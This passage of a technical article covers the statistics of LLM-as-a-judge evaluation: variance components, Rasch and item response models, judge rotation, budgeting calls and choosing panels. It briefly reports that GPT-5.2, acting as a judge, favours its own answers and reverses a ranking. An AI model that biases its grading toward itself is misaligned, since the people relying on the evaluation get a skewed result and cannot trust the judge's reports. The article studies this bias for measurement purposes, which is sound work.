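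Messing showed this effect with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Five wordings and three judges gave 15 combinations. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one combination included the average over all 15 reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Messing's wider intervals included the average at least 95% of the time. The test used the panel's own average as its target, not the human votes, so it shows how far one judge can differ from a panel but not whether the panel is right.

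Averaging also raised agreement with individual human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer separately and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many requests. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many requests as one judge and one wording, and reduce the error by only about another 5%. Most of the gain comes from collecting more ratings, since using fewer items and more judges without increasing the number of ratings would reduce the error by just 9%.

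The framework isn't entirely consistent about judges. Messing treats them as fixed, because teams choose them deliberately, but the interval still allows for new judges. This makes it too wide for a team that cares only about its own panel. In simulations, it contained the panel's true value 99% to 100% of the time.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

The audit *LLM Judges as Raters* applies these ideas to real scores. Its author fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. Twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. Each score is the sum of marks for five competencies and ranges from 0 to 1,000. A second set contained 1,400 English essays, each already scored by two trained raters.

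On the Brazilian essays, differences between essays and their topics made up 60.2% of the variance. Differences in judges' severity made up 16.7%, disagreement about particular essays 14.3%, disagreement about topics 1.0% and differences between repeats 7.8%. The resulting coefficients are .91 for a repeat by the same judge, .72 when the judge may change and .60 when the level of the scores also matters. The coefficients fall much as they do in Kishore's simulation, even though this part of the audit used only one wording and so could not measure wording as a separate source of error.

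The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. Their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores (.50 and .53). On the English essays, the standard deviation of the judges' severity was 8 to 15 times the value implied by the difference between the two trained raters.

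Severity also depended on the wording. When the instruction was independently reworded, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau = .89) but changed more in English (tau = .56). A correction for severity may therefore stop working when the team changes the prompt.

The audit also tested how much such a correction achieves. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human reference but failed by the score of Nova Lite, an Amazon model. Comparing the judge with people on 100 essays and then adjusting its average cut that share to 10%. However, the share that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The adjustment removed the severity but left the disagreement about particular essays. (The reference scores came from essay-correction websites and contain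 errors of their own, so some of the remaining disagreement isn't the judge's fault.)

Subtracting the same number from every score can also be too simple. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones. This pattern was absent in one of the remaining sets and reversed in the other.

### Halo and new versions

Halo is the tendency to let a general impression influence separate marks. A judge that gives an essay's argument a high mark may also mark its grammar too generously. To measure halo, the audit estimated each essay's quality and each judge's severity, removed both from the marks, and calculated how strongly the remaining variation was correlated across competencies.

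LLM judges showed less halo than trained human raters when both marked the same English essays on the same criteria. The judges' median halo was .19 on one set of essays, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on the other, against .53 and .59. The planned comparison had suggested that judges had as much halo as people or more, but in that comparison the judges marked Brazilian essays and the people marked English ones, on different criteria. Because the matched comparison was run only after the first result was known, the audit treats the question as open.

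Asking six cheaper judges for each competency in a separate request cut the median halo from .31 to .16. If the retailer wants separate marks for correctness, relevance and politeness, it should ask for each one in its own request.

A new version of a judge model can score more harshly or more leniently than the old one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five replacements in the audit shifted severity by more than chance could explain, and the smallest shift was 19 points. The judges ran on a commercial platform, so changes in its software may have contributed.

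Such shifts clearly changed the judges' agreement with human scores in four of the five cases, although the audit had predicted no change. Agreement is still an inefficient way to detect a shift, since it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or by how much. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, while the smallest needed about 100. The retailer could keep a similar set of saved replies and grade them with both versions whenever a judge changes. It should do this before the old version becomes unavailable, as happened with one of the audit's judges partway through the study.

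### Rasch models

Variance components describe a panel as a whole. To find out which judge is harsh, or which part of the scale works badly, the team needs estimates for each of them. The many-facet Rasch model provides these:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = item's quality − criterion's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for k

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other. Suppose Y is one log-odds unit more severe than X. If X has a 50% chance of accepting a borderline reply, Y has a 27% chance. If X has a 98% chance of accepting an easy reply, Y has a 95% chance. The same difference in severity lowers the chance of acceptance by 23 percentage points for the borderline reply and 3 for the easy one. In an analysis of raw verdicts, part of this would appear as an item × judge interaction, although Y is equally strict with both replies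 in the Rasch model.

The usual model assumes that a judge's severity does not depend on the item or the order of grading. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses extensions that relax these assumptions or let some raters be more consistent than others.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch models to compare nine recent language models with people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine language models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were less reluctant to call a comment hateful.

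The average hid differences between questions. The judges were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech" but generally less willing than expected to say that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine judges significantly less likely to choose more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected judge, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

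Rasch models can also reveal problems with a rating scale that agreement statistics miss. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds between answers were out of order, which happens when some middle answer is never the most likely one. Yet the judges' alpha on the violence question was .758, which many researchers would accept. The judges agreed with each other but used the five options as if there were fewer. A team with this problem could merge the unused options.

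### Item response models with wordings as test questions

Rasch models belong to a family called item response theory, which testers developed to estimate students' ability from their answers. Many other models in the family let test questions differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch researchers reject this on principle. If the data don't fit the Rasch model, they look for a fault in the questions or the raters instead of adding parameters.

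*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes the flexible approach. It treats the item being graded as the student and each version of the prompt as a test question:

chance of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here θ is the item's quality, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own thresholds β, one for each score, and its own discrimination α. When α is high, a small difference in quality is enough to change the score.

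The study gave seven judges an original prompt and three altered copies, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. It calculated prompt consistency, which measures how much the spread in quality among items with the same score differs between versions, with lower values being better. It also calculated marginal reliability, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that isn't due to uncertainty.

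No judge met the study's standards for both prompt consistency (at most .10) and marginal reliability (at least .70) on every criterion. For judgments of images, marginal reliability was high (.80 to .96) but prompt consistency was poor (.16 to 1.32). So a judge can separate items clearly and still be sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

The prompt consistency figure cannot detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typing error made a judge score every item exactly one point lower, the same items would still share a score, so the variation within each group would be unchanged and the figure would be a perfect 0. The shift would show up in the thresholds β, so a team that uses this method should check them too.

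### Are the same items hard for people and judges?

A Rasch model also predicts each rating, and large gaps between predicted and actual ratings show where the model fails. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used these gaps to examine whether people and LLM judges have trouble with the same items. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open LLMs. Every rater scored each summary on four criteria.

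The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of .37, while the average gaps for each criterion correlated at only .09. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the correlation for quality rose to .69, but the correlation for the gaps stayed at .09. Judges had unusually large gaps on factual consistency, while people had unusually large gaps on coherence.

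This suggests that the retailer's judges may not be erratic on the same replies that Ana and Ben find hard. That seems to conflict with *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which found that a model's labels generally changed more between prompts on texts that people had disagreed about. But Cong and colleagues' measure covers more than disagreement. Their model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, so a fluent summary full of factual errors produces large gaps even if every rater gives it the same scores. Some of the mismatch may come from this simplification.

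The essay audit had a similar problem. A judge's marks for the five competencies moved together more closely than the Rasch model allows, so the model fit poorly. The author therefore checked every conclusion about severity against simple averages. This check is a sensible precaution for any team with a crossed design, where every judge scores every essay.

### How far to trust the components

The intervals in Kishore's table show the main weakness of generalizability studies. With only three judges, the variance due to severity could be from 0.020 to 4.136. Putting those limits into the formula gives a dependability coefficient for a single rating between .70 and .19, a range too wide to be useful. The generalizability coefficient is less affected because it leaves severity out.

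The interval for item × judge, 0.126 to 0.191, looks much more precise because all 120 requests contribute to it. But it assumes that other judges would disagree with one another about as much as these three do. Anand used the same kind of model to measure systems instead of single items and found that this assumption can fail. On MT-Bench questions, the highest coefficient that a single judge could reach with unlimited items was .80 when the panel contained six current judges. It fell to .60 when Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, so readers need a list of the judges to interpret a published coefficient.

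The model also treats scores as evenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. This assumption is doubtful for most rating scales, and more so when most items get the top score. Kishore recommends checking the results with a model designed for ordered categories. When Messing repeated the analysis of multiple-choice questions on the log-odds scale, items still accounted for about 71% of the variance, but the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. The ranking of sources by size may therefore be more reliable than the exact percentages.

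Framings are easier to add than judges, and Kishore suggests using six to ten framings that experts have checked. Bayesian methods at least include the uncertainty in the final figure. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, gives intervals for the coefficients themselves.

The retailer has only two judges, X and Y, and the difference between them can't show how much judges vary in general. The team should treat X and Y as fixed and report the difference, for example that Y's pass rate is 12 percentage points lower than X's. It should also list the replies on which X and Y disagree, so that Ana and Ben can read them.

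## Deciding how many judges, wordings, items and repeats to use

A team that has estimated its variance components can predict how reliable another set of ratings would be before paying for it. The retailer could grade each reply five times with judge X, or once with each of several judges and wordings. Plans that cost about the same can differ substantially in reliability.

### Projecting a design from a pilot

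Averaging several ratings reduces a source of error only if the ratings differ in the condition that causes it. To project a design, the team therefore divides each variance component by the number of different conditions in the average. With f framings, j judges and r repeats of each combination, the error that can change the order of the items is

V(order) = V(item × framing)/f + V(item × judge)/j + V(item × judge × framing)/(f × j) + V(repeat)/(f × j × r)

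In Kishore's simulated requests, these four components are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. With two framings, two judges and one repeat, the terms become 0.052/2 = 0.026, 0.154/2 = 0.077, 0.072/4 = 0.018 and 0.108/4 = 0.027, which add up to 0.148. The item component is 1.089, so the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.148) = .88. Kishore projects other designs in the same way:

| Ratings of each request | Calls | Generalizability | Dependability |
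|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| One judge, one wording, five repeats | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| One judge, four wordings | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| Three judges, one wording | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| Two judges, two wordings | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| Three judges, four wordings | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| Three judges, four wordings, five repeats | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Adding four repeats raises the coefficient by .04, while adding two judges raises it by .13. Test developers have long used the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the effect of extra ratings, but *Minimizing the number of observations* (1988) points out that it doesn't extend to designs with more than one facet. If all the error in a single rating were random noise, five ratings would have a reliability of 5 × .74/(1 + 4 × .74) = .93, but the five repeats here reach only .78.

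The same components suggest a cheaper plan than any in the table. If three judges grade every request, each using a different wording, all the error is divided by three and the coefficient is .89 with three calls per request. Four judges with four wordings would reach .92 with four calls. Pairing each judge with one wording would ruin a study of why judges disagree, but it does no harm when the team only needs a good average.

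The best plan also depends on the claim the team wants to make. If the team treats its one judge as fixed, adding wordings raises the coefficient more than adding repeats. For a typical judge in Kishore's data, the coefficient is .84 with a single rating, .90 with five repeats and .96 with four wordings.

Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on multiple-choice questions, where the answer key shows the true accuracy. A plan based on a 30-question pilot used every available question before adding wordings. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as that plan.

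### The ceiling for a single judge

Kishore's coefficients describe how well ratings distinguish between requests. A team choosing a chatbot needs ratings that distinguish between chatbots, so it has to treat the system as the thing measured. Anand did this with about 350,000 judgments. On each of three public benchmarks, 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) answered the same questions, and nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5.

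When two systems answer the same questions and the same judges score both, a hard question or a harsh judge lowers both averages and leaves the difference unchanged. The remaining error comes from the ways in which questions and judges favour particular systems. With n items, it is

V(error) = V(system × item)/n + V(system × judge)/j + V(system × item × judge)/(n × j) + V(repeat)/(n × j × r)

Suppose there is one judge. As n grows, every term shrinks toward zero except V(system × judge), the only one not divided by n. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

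ceiling = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

If a judge favours bullet points, a chatbot that uses them will have an advantage on every question, so adding questions can't remove it. On MT-Bench, V(system) was 0.044 and V(system × judge) was about 0.029, which gives a ceiling of .60 on the reliability of a single judge. One judge reaches .46 with 30 questions and .54 with 80.

Anand calculated the ceiling for three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) and for a set of questions screened for how well they distinguish between systems. Anand's main panel consists of the six current judges and excludes the weak, outdated and duplicate ones. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a coefficient of .80 with 30 questions and three repeats.

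| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine-judge data | Judges needed, six-judge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | .746 | .929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 | 2 | 1 |

One current judge can reach .80 on three of the four sets. Judges and items play symmetrical roles in the formula, so adding only one of them eventually stops helping, although Anand concludes that this is true of items and not of judges. Adding judges doesn't shrink V(system × item)/n, so on 30 MT-Bench questions even an unlimited number of judges would reach only .82. That limit is barely above .80, which is why the table lists 25 judges there. With the same variance components, about five judges would be enough for 80 questions. That would take 400 calls per system with one repeat, instead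 of 2,250.

The numbers of items and judges should therefore grow together. If every judge grades every item once, the error is smallest when the ratio of items to judges equals V(system × item)/V(system × judge), which is about 10 on MT-Bench. Anand's best plans are close to this ratio, with 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 calls, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080. Having each judge grade each question only once was best at every budget, because repeats reduce only the random noise, while new questions also reduce the system × item term.

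The choice of items also matters. To build the screened set, Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate questions and kept those on which their scores differed most. On this set, V(system) was ten times as large as on MT-Bench, though the interactions were larger too. Such a set helps to rank systems but will exaggerate the differences that ordinary users would notice.

Other studies support the order of priorities. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had each of several judges rank ten models ten times at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts in about 5% of repeated comparisons, but its top three models were the same in all ten runs on both pairwise benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a noisier judge, and its top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs on Arena-Hard. For separating models next to each other in the ranking, the sample of questions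 mattered more than the repeats. With 500 Arena-Hard questions, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate, and the same number would have been too close even if its verdicts had never varied.

Changing the judge had a larger effect on the ranking. Gemini reproduced 12 of the 15 expected orderings in every run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. That test is strict, because one odd run counts as a failure. Ten of the 15 held in a majority of each judge's runs.

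The same algebra applies to AI agents, which work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about .10, because each model had been tested with few scaffolds. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable (.94 to .99) than rankings of the models themselves (.15 to .84). Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench likewise falls from .60 to .40 when the goal is to compare models rather than combinations of model and prompt.

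### The smallest difference worth reporting

A coefficient doesn't show whether a gap of 0.2 points means anything. For that, Anand uses the minimum detectable difference:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × V(error))

The 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, V(error) is about 0.052 and the result is 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale. The result falls to 0.54 with 80 questions and to 0.47 with an unlimited number.

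The name is slightly too strong, because a true difference of exactly 0.63 would be statistically significant only about half of the time. To find the difference it would detect four times out of five, the team should replace 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the figure to 0.90.

For the other sets, the minimum with 30 questions was 0.58 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on the screened set. But the systems' averages span 2.63 points on the screened set, against 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to this span, MT-Bench has the largest minimum.

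Anand then collected improvements reported in published papers. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale, and none reached 0.54. The improvements may still be real, because the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel, a general-purpose rubric and systems that differ widely. A judge may respond more similarly to two versions of one model, which would make smaller differences detectable. But researchers need to measure this rather than assume it, and only about a fifth of the papers Anand examined stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

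### Changing the protocol before adding judges

Part of MT-Bench's low ceiling came from Anand's rubric. With MT-Bench's own instruction, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from .623 to .798 on the same systems, questions and judges. The number of judges needed for .80 fell from 18 to 3. All three features changed at once, so we can't tell which one helped. The minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so most of the gain came from a wider spread between the systems' scores.

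This comparison also shows why estimates of the number of items needed are unreliable when the target is close to the ceiling. Before Anand matched the data, the ceiling for one judge was .804 and reaching .80 took 860 questions, but after matching, the ceiling was .798 and no number of questions was enough. The trade-off between judges and questions is more stable at a target of .75, where two judges with 30 questions are equivalent to one judge with 77.

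Pairwise grading raised the ceiling much further. In Anand's small test against a fixed baseline, the ceiling was .986 (95% interval .934 to 1.000) when every pair appeared in both orders. Without the oldest models it was .954 to .974, so one judge would seem to be enough.

That conclusion doesn't apply to chatbots that perform similarly. The ceiling is high partly because the systems were so unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%. V(system × judge) was still 0.0011, which puts the minimum detectable difference for one judge at 9.2 percentage points even with unlimited questions. With 500 questions it is 10.1 points, and a second judge lowers it to 7.5. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points. By these figures, most of the error at 500 questions comes from using one judge, whereas Anand attributes the difficulty of detecting such differences to the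 few hundred questions in a typical benchmark. The estimate is rough because it is based on 11 systems and four judges.

Pairwise grading also requires judging each pair in both orders. The first answer gained 8.6 points on average, but the gain varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 for one of them, so it doesn't cancel out when a team always shows its own systems first.

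### Sharing out the calls

Having all the judges grade every answer is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, compared three ways to spend a fixed number of judge calls per question:

- All the judges grade each answer, so the system writes few answers.
- The system writes a new answer for every call, and a judge drawn at random grades it.
- The system writes a new answer for every call, and the judges take turns.

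Let n be the number of questions, B the number of calls per question and K the number of judges. V(answer) is the variance between a system's answers to the same question, V(judge) is the variance between judges' average scores for that system, and V(residual) is the remaining variance. The last column uses GPT-5.2's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, with five judges and five calls per question. For GPT-5.2, V(answer) is 0.076, V(judge) is 0.339 and V(residual) is 0.564.

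| Method | Variance of the system's average score | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | [K × V(answer) + V(residual)] / (n × B) | 0.944/400 = 0.00236 |
| Random judge | [V(answer) + V(judge) + V(residual)] / (n × B) | 0.979/400 = 0.00245 |
| Rotation | [V(answer) + V(residual)] / (n × B) | 0.640/400 = 0.00160 |

Rotation has the lowest variance for two reasons: every judge is used equally often, so the differences between judges cancel, and no two calls go to the same answer. If one randomly chosen judge graded everything, the variance would be 0.00160 + 0.339, and extra calls would not reduce the 0.339. All four figures leave out the variance due to the choice of questions (0.634/80 = 0.0079), which is the same for every method.

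Zhu and colleagues then ranked five models 5,000 times with each method and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice.

| Method | Top model differs, 5 calls per question | Top model differs, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| Random judge | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, using a single judge gave a different winner 20% of the time, while rotation and the other two methods never did. Rotation's advantage over those two therefore depends on the benchmark.

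The comparison counts only judge calls. Rotation needed five answers to each question, while the all-judges method needed one, so rotation could lose its advantage where answers are expensive to produce. Rotation also assumes that the judges cost the same. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) considers prices and noise levels that differ between judges and items, and argues that splitting the budget equally is then usually wasteful.

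The retailer has one saved reply to each message, but it can rotate across messages. It should shuffle them first, or one judge might get all the questions about returns. Anand's MT-Bench components show how much this could gain for 80 calls per system:

| Use of 80 calls | Coefficient | MDD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 80 questions | .54 | 0.54 |
| Five judges, all grading the same 16 questions | .61 | 0.47 |
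| Five judges in rotation, 16 different questions each | .76 | 0.33 |

Rotating judges across questions divides V(system × judge) by five and still covers 80 questions. Anand's best plans don't get this gain because they have every judge grade every item.

### Why severity cancels and the winner still changes

Anand's formula omits judge severity, but Zhu and colleagues report that differences between judges account for over 94% of the variance in a score from a single judge. If severity cancels when the same judge grades every system, it seems odd that a single judge picks the wrong winner half the time.

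The explanation lies in what their judge component contains. They estimated it separately for each system, so it combines a judge's general severity with its reaction to that system. Their average scores for the two leading models show both effects:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
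| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| Average | 8.75 | 8.72 | +0.03 |

As a judge, Gemini scores both models more than a point higher than GPT-5.2 does. This leniency doesn't change which model wins, but GPT-5.2's preference for its own answers reverses their order.

The published averages for the three leading models let us separate the two effects. The judge component averages 0.40 for these models. About 0.38 of that is severity toward all three, which cancels when one judge grades them all. The remaining 0.02 is system × judge variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15 points, much larger than the 0.03-point gap between the two leaders. Two of the five judges put a model other than Gemini first, and Qwen scores Gemini and itself almost equally. A judge drawn at random will therefore fail to pick Gemini, the panel's winner,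 about half the time, however many answers it grades.

A judge's severity cancels out of the comparison only if the systems share their judges, a point Hardy and colleagues make about evaluation conditions in general. Even drawing a judge at random for each reply can distort the comparison, because one chatbot may get the harsher judge more often. The retailer should have the same judge score both chatbots' replies to each message, using the same wording.

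### What more judges cannot add

Rotation recovers the average that the whole panel would have given, but that average may be wrong. In the table above, the panel's average includes GPT-5.2's preference for its own answers, and it would also include any fault that all five judges share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared faults limit a panel. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had given their answers, and the majority served as the gold label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

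effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation]

Nine judges with an average pairwise correlation of .391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .391) = 2.2 independent judges. Five judges are already equivalent to 2.0, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.6. The panel's majority vote matched the gold label 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge matched it 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A team without gold labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so using a panel can still protect it from choosing a bad one.

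This is consistent with Anand, who confirmed that averaging several judges reduces V(system × judge) about as much as the formula predicts. Errors that judges share aren't in that component, because they look like real differences between systems. Anand found a sign of this on news summaries, where going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from .71 to .96 but the rank correlation with experts only from .60 to .71.

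Human panels have a similar limit, since a lenient rater is lenient on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset. Relative to the differences between systems, the rater × system variance on Anand's news summaries was 0.34 for experts and 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges. Replacing LLM judges with a few people would therefore make comparisons less precise, although it might make them more valid.

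### From pilot to budget

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a new chatbot has a higher pass rate than the old one. It can plan the evaluation in four steps:

1. Pilot. Collect both chatbots' replies to 60 customer messages. Have X and Y grade all of them under both wordings, twice, which takes 960 calls. Messing found that a small pilot led to the same broad advice as a run eight times as large.
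2. Estimate. Calculate the variance components, with the chatbot as the thing measured. With only two chatbots and two judges, some of them will be too uncertain to use, so also compare the chatbots directly under each combination of judge and wording. In a larger panel, repeat the analysis without each judge in turn. When Messing did this on the safety benchmark, the judges' share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83%.
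3. Project. Decide on the smallest difference that would change the decision, then find the cheapest design that can detect it. Try high and low values for the uncertain components.
4. Spend. Put the money into whichever condition contributes most to the remaining error. Rotate the judges and wordings across messages, and keep the pairing the same for both chatbots.

Suppose a five-point difference in pass rate would matter. In the pilot, the same judge with the same wording gave the two chatbots different verdicts on 36% of messages. The difference on one message is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about .36. To detect a five-point difference four times out of five, the team needs a standard error of .05/2.8 = .018, which requires about .36/.018² ≈ 1,100 messages. If these are split evenly among X1, X2, Y1 and Y2, each grades about 275, and the evaluation takes 2,200 calls. Using all four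 on every message would take 8,800.

If the retailer can collect only 500 messages, the smallest difference it can detect that reliably is 7.5 points. Both figures apply only to these two judges and two wordings. If the pilot shows the new chatbot ahead under version 1 and behind under version 2, more messages will not resolve the disagreement, and the team should use its next calls to test additional wordings.

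## Choosing which judges, wordings and human raters to include

Once the team knows how many judges, wordings and human raters its budget allows, it has to choose which ones to use. Many evaluators keep the candidates that agree most with one another or with experts. Others prefer the most varied panel, or one that represents the people whose judgment matters. These rules can produce different panels from the same candidates.

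### Appraisers that agree with one another

Choosing by mutual agreement is attractive because it needs no gold labels. It also has a sound basis when appraisers make their mistakes independently. If two appraisers are right with probabilities a and b, whatever the correct verdict is, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose three appraisers are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of replies. The first agrees with the second on 74% of replies and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The most accurate appraiser therefore agrees most with the others.

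Shared mistakes break this pattern. Two judges that are each right on 70% of replies and make identical mistakes agree on every reply. Each of them agrees with a person who is right 90% of the time on only 66%, so the rule keeps the judges and drops the person. Something similar happens in the eight-reply example from the start:

| Appraiser | Average agreement with the other three | Matches with the gold label |
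|---|---|---|
| X1 | 5.0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Y1 | 5.0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| X2 | 4.3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Ana, first pass | 3.7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

*LISAA* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to choose judges for a benchmark of security awareness. The benchmark gives chatbots requests with a hidden risk, such as how to silence reminders to change a password. A response scores 1 if it helps without a warning, 2 if it helps but warns, and 3 if it refuses and warns. The candidate judges were the 63 models the benchmark grades. Cohen and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every group of three or more unrelated models and chose the group with the highest value: GPT-5-mini, Grok-4-fast and Mistral-small-24b. They chose the prompt by trying many versions by hand.

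They had chosen the three judges by mutual agreement, without using human scores. They then compared the judges with three students who had scored 90 responses. The judges' rank correlations with the students' majority score were .91, .91 and .87, and all three judges were among the five best candidates.

The task made this likely, because the judges were given the hidden risk and the scale depends mostly on whether the response complies and whether it warns. The students gave different scores to only one of the 90 responses, although they could revise their scores after a discussion. With so little room for interpretation, judges that agree are probably agreeing on the right score, which Cohen and colleagues call the latent truth. The retailer's judges, however, could just as easily agree on the wrong return deadline.

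The credibility of this choice of judges depends on the comparison with people, which covers responses from only three older models. The rule also tends to select the smallest panel allowed, because adding a judge usually lowers the panel's average agreement.

### Appraisers that agree with experts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge on four sets of answers that experts had graded. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

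| Prompting method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' rubric in one prompt | .134 | .098 | .120 | .038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | .131 | .436 | .129 | .133 |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | .136 | .235 | not tested | not tested |
| One request per required element | not tested | not tested | .144 | .086 |
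| Prompt tuned on synthetic answers | .202 | .469 | .122 | .188 |

The plain rubric was best on three sets and nearly tied for best on the essays. But with smaller models, a separate request for each element worked better on the biology answers and cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from .263 to .155. The team should therefore compare combinations of judge and prompt, since the best prompt for one judge may not be the best for another.

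Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic answers too closely. That may be true in general, but on the DNA task four of the five models had the same error with the tuned prompt (.188), and their comparisons with the baseline had identical standard errors. This would happen if the prompt had made all four models give the same fixed score to every answer.

The study's main claim, that the plain rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, depends on comparisons with two weak baselines, an older model trained for grading and the small GPT-4.1 nano. But the study did well to select GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric as the best combination using the harmful requests and the DNA task, before comparing it with non-experts on the essays and biology answers. Its error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, where the difference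 could be due to chance. Only three people graded each set.

Choosing the judge that agrees best with experts is usually the best rule for questions of fact, though that judge will inherit any bias the experts have. The rule is less useful for choosing among framings. RAND's prompts differed in much more than wording, but if two framings are equivalent, the one that matches the experts slightly better on a small sample may do so by chance, and averaging over both is safer.

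### Appraisers that make different mistakes

Varied judges help because shared mistakes reduce a panel's effective size. By the formula for effective votes, five judges whose errors correlate at .6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × .6) ≈ 1.5 independent judges. At a correlation of .3, they are equivalent to about 2.3.

In Kohli's panel of nine, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from .16 to .60, so some pairs were much more useful together than others. Yet all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the wrong verdicts on those items, the judge called two sentences contradictory when they weren't.

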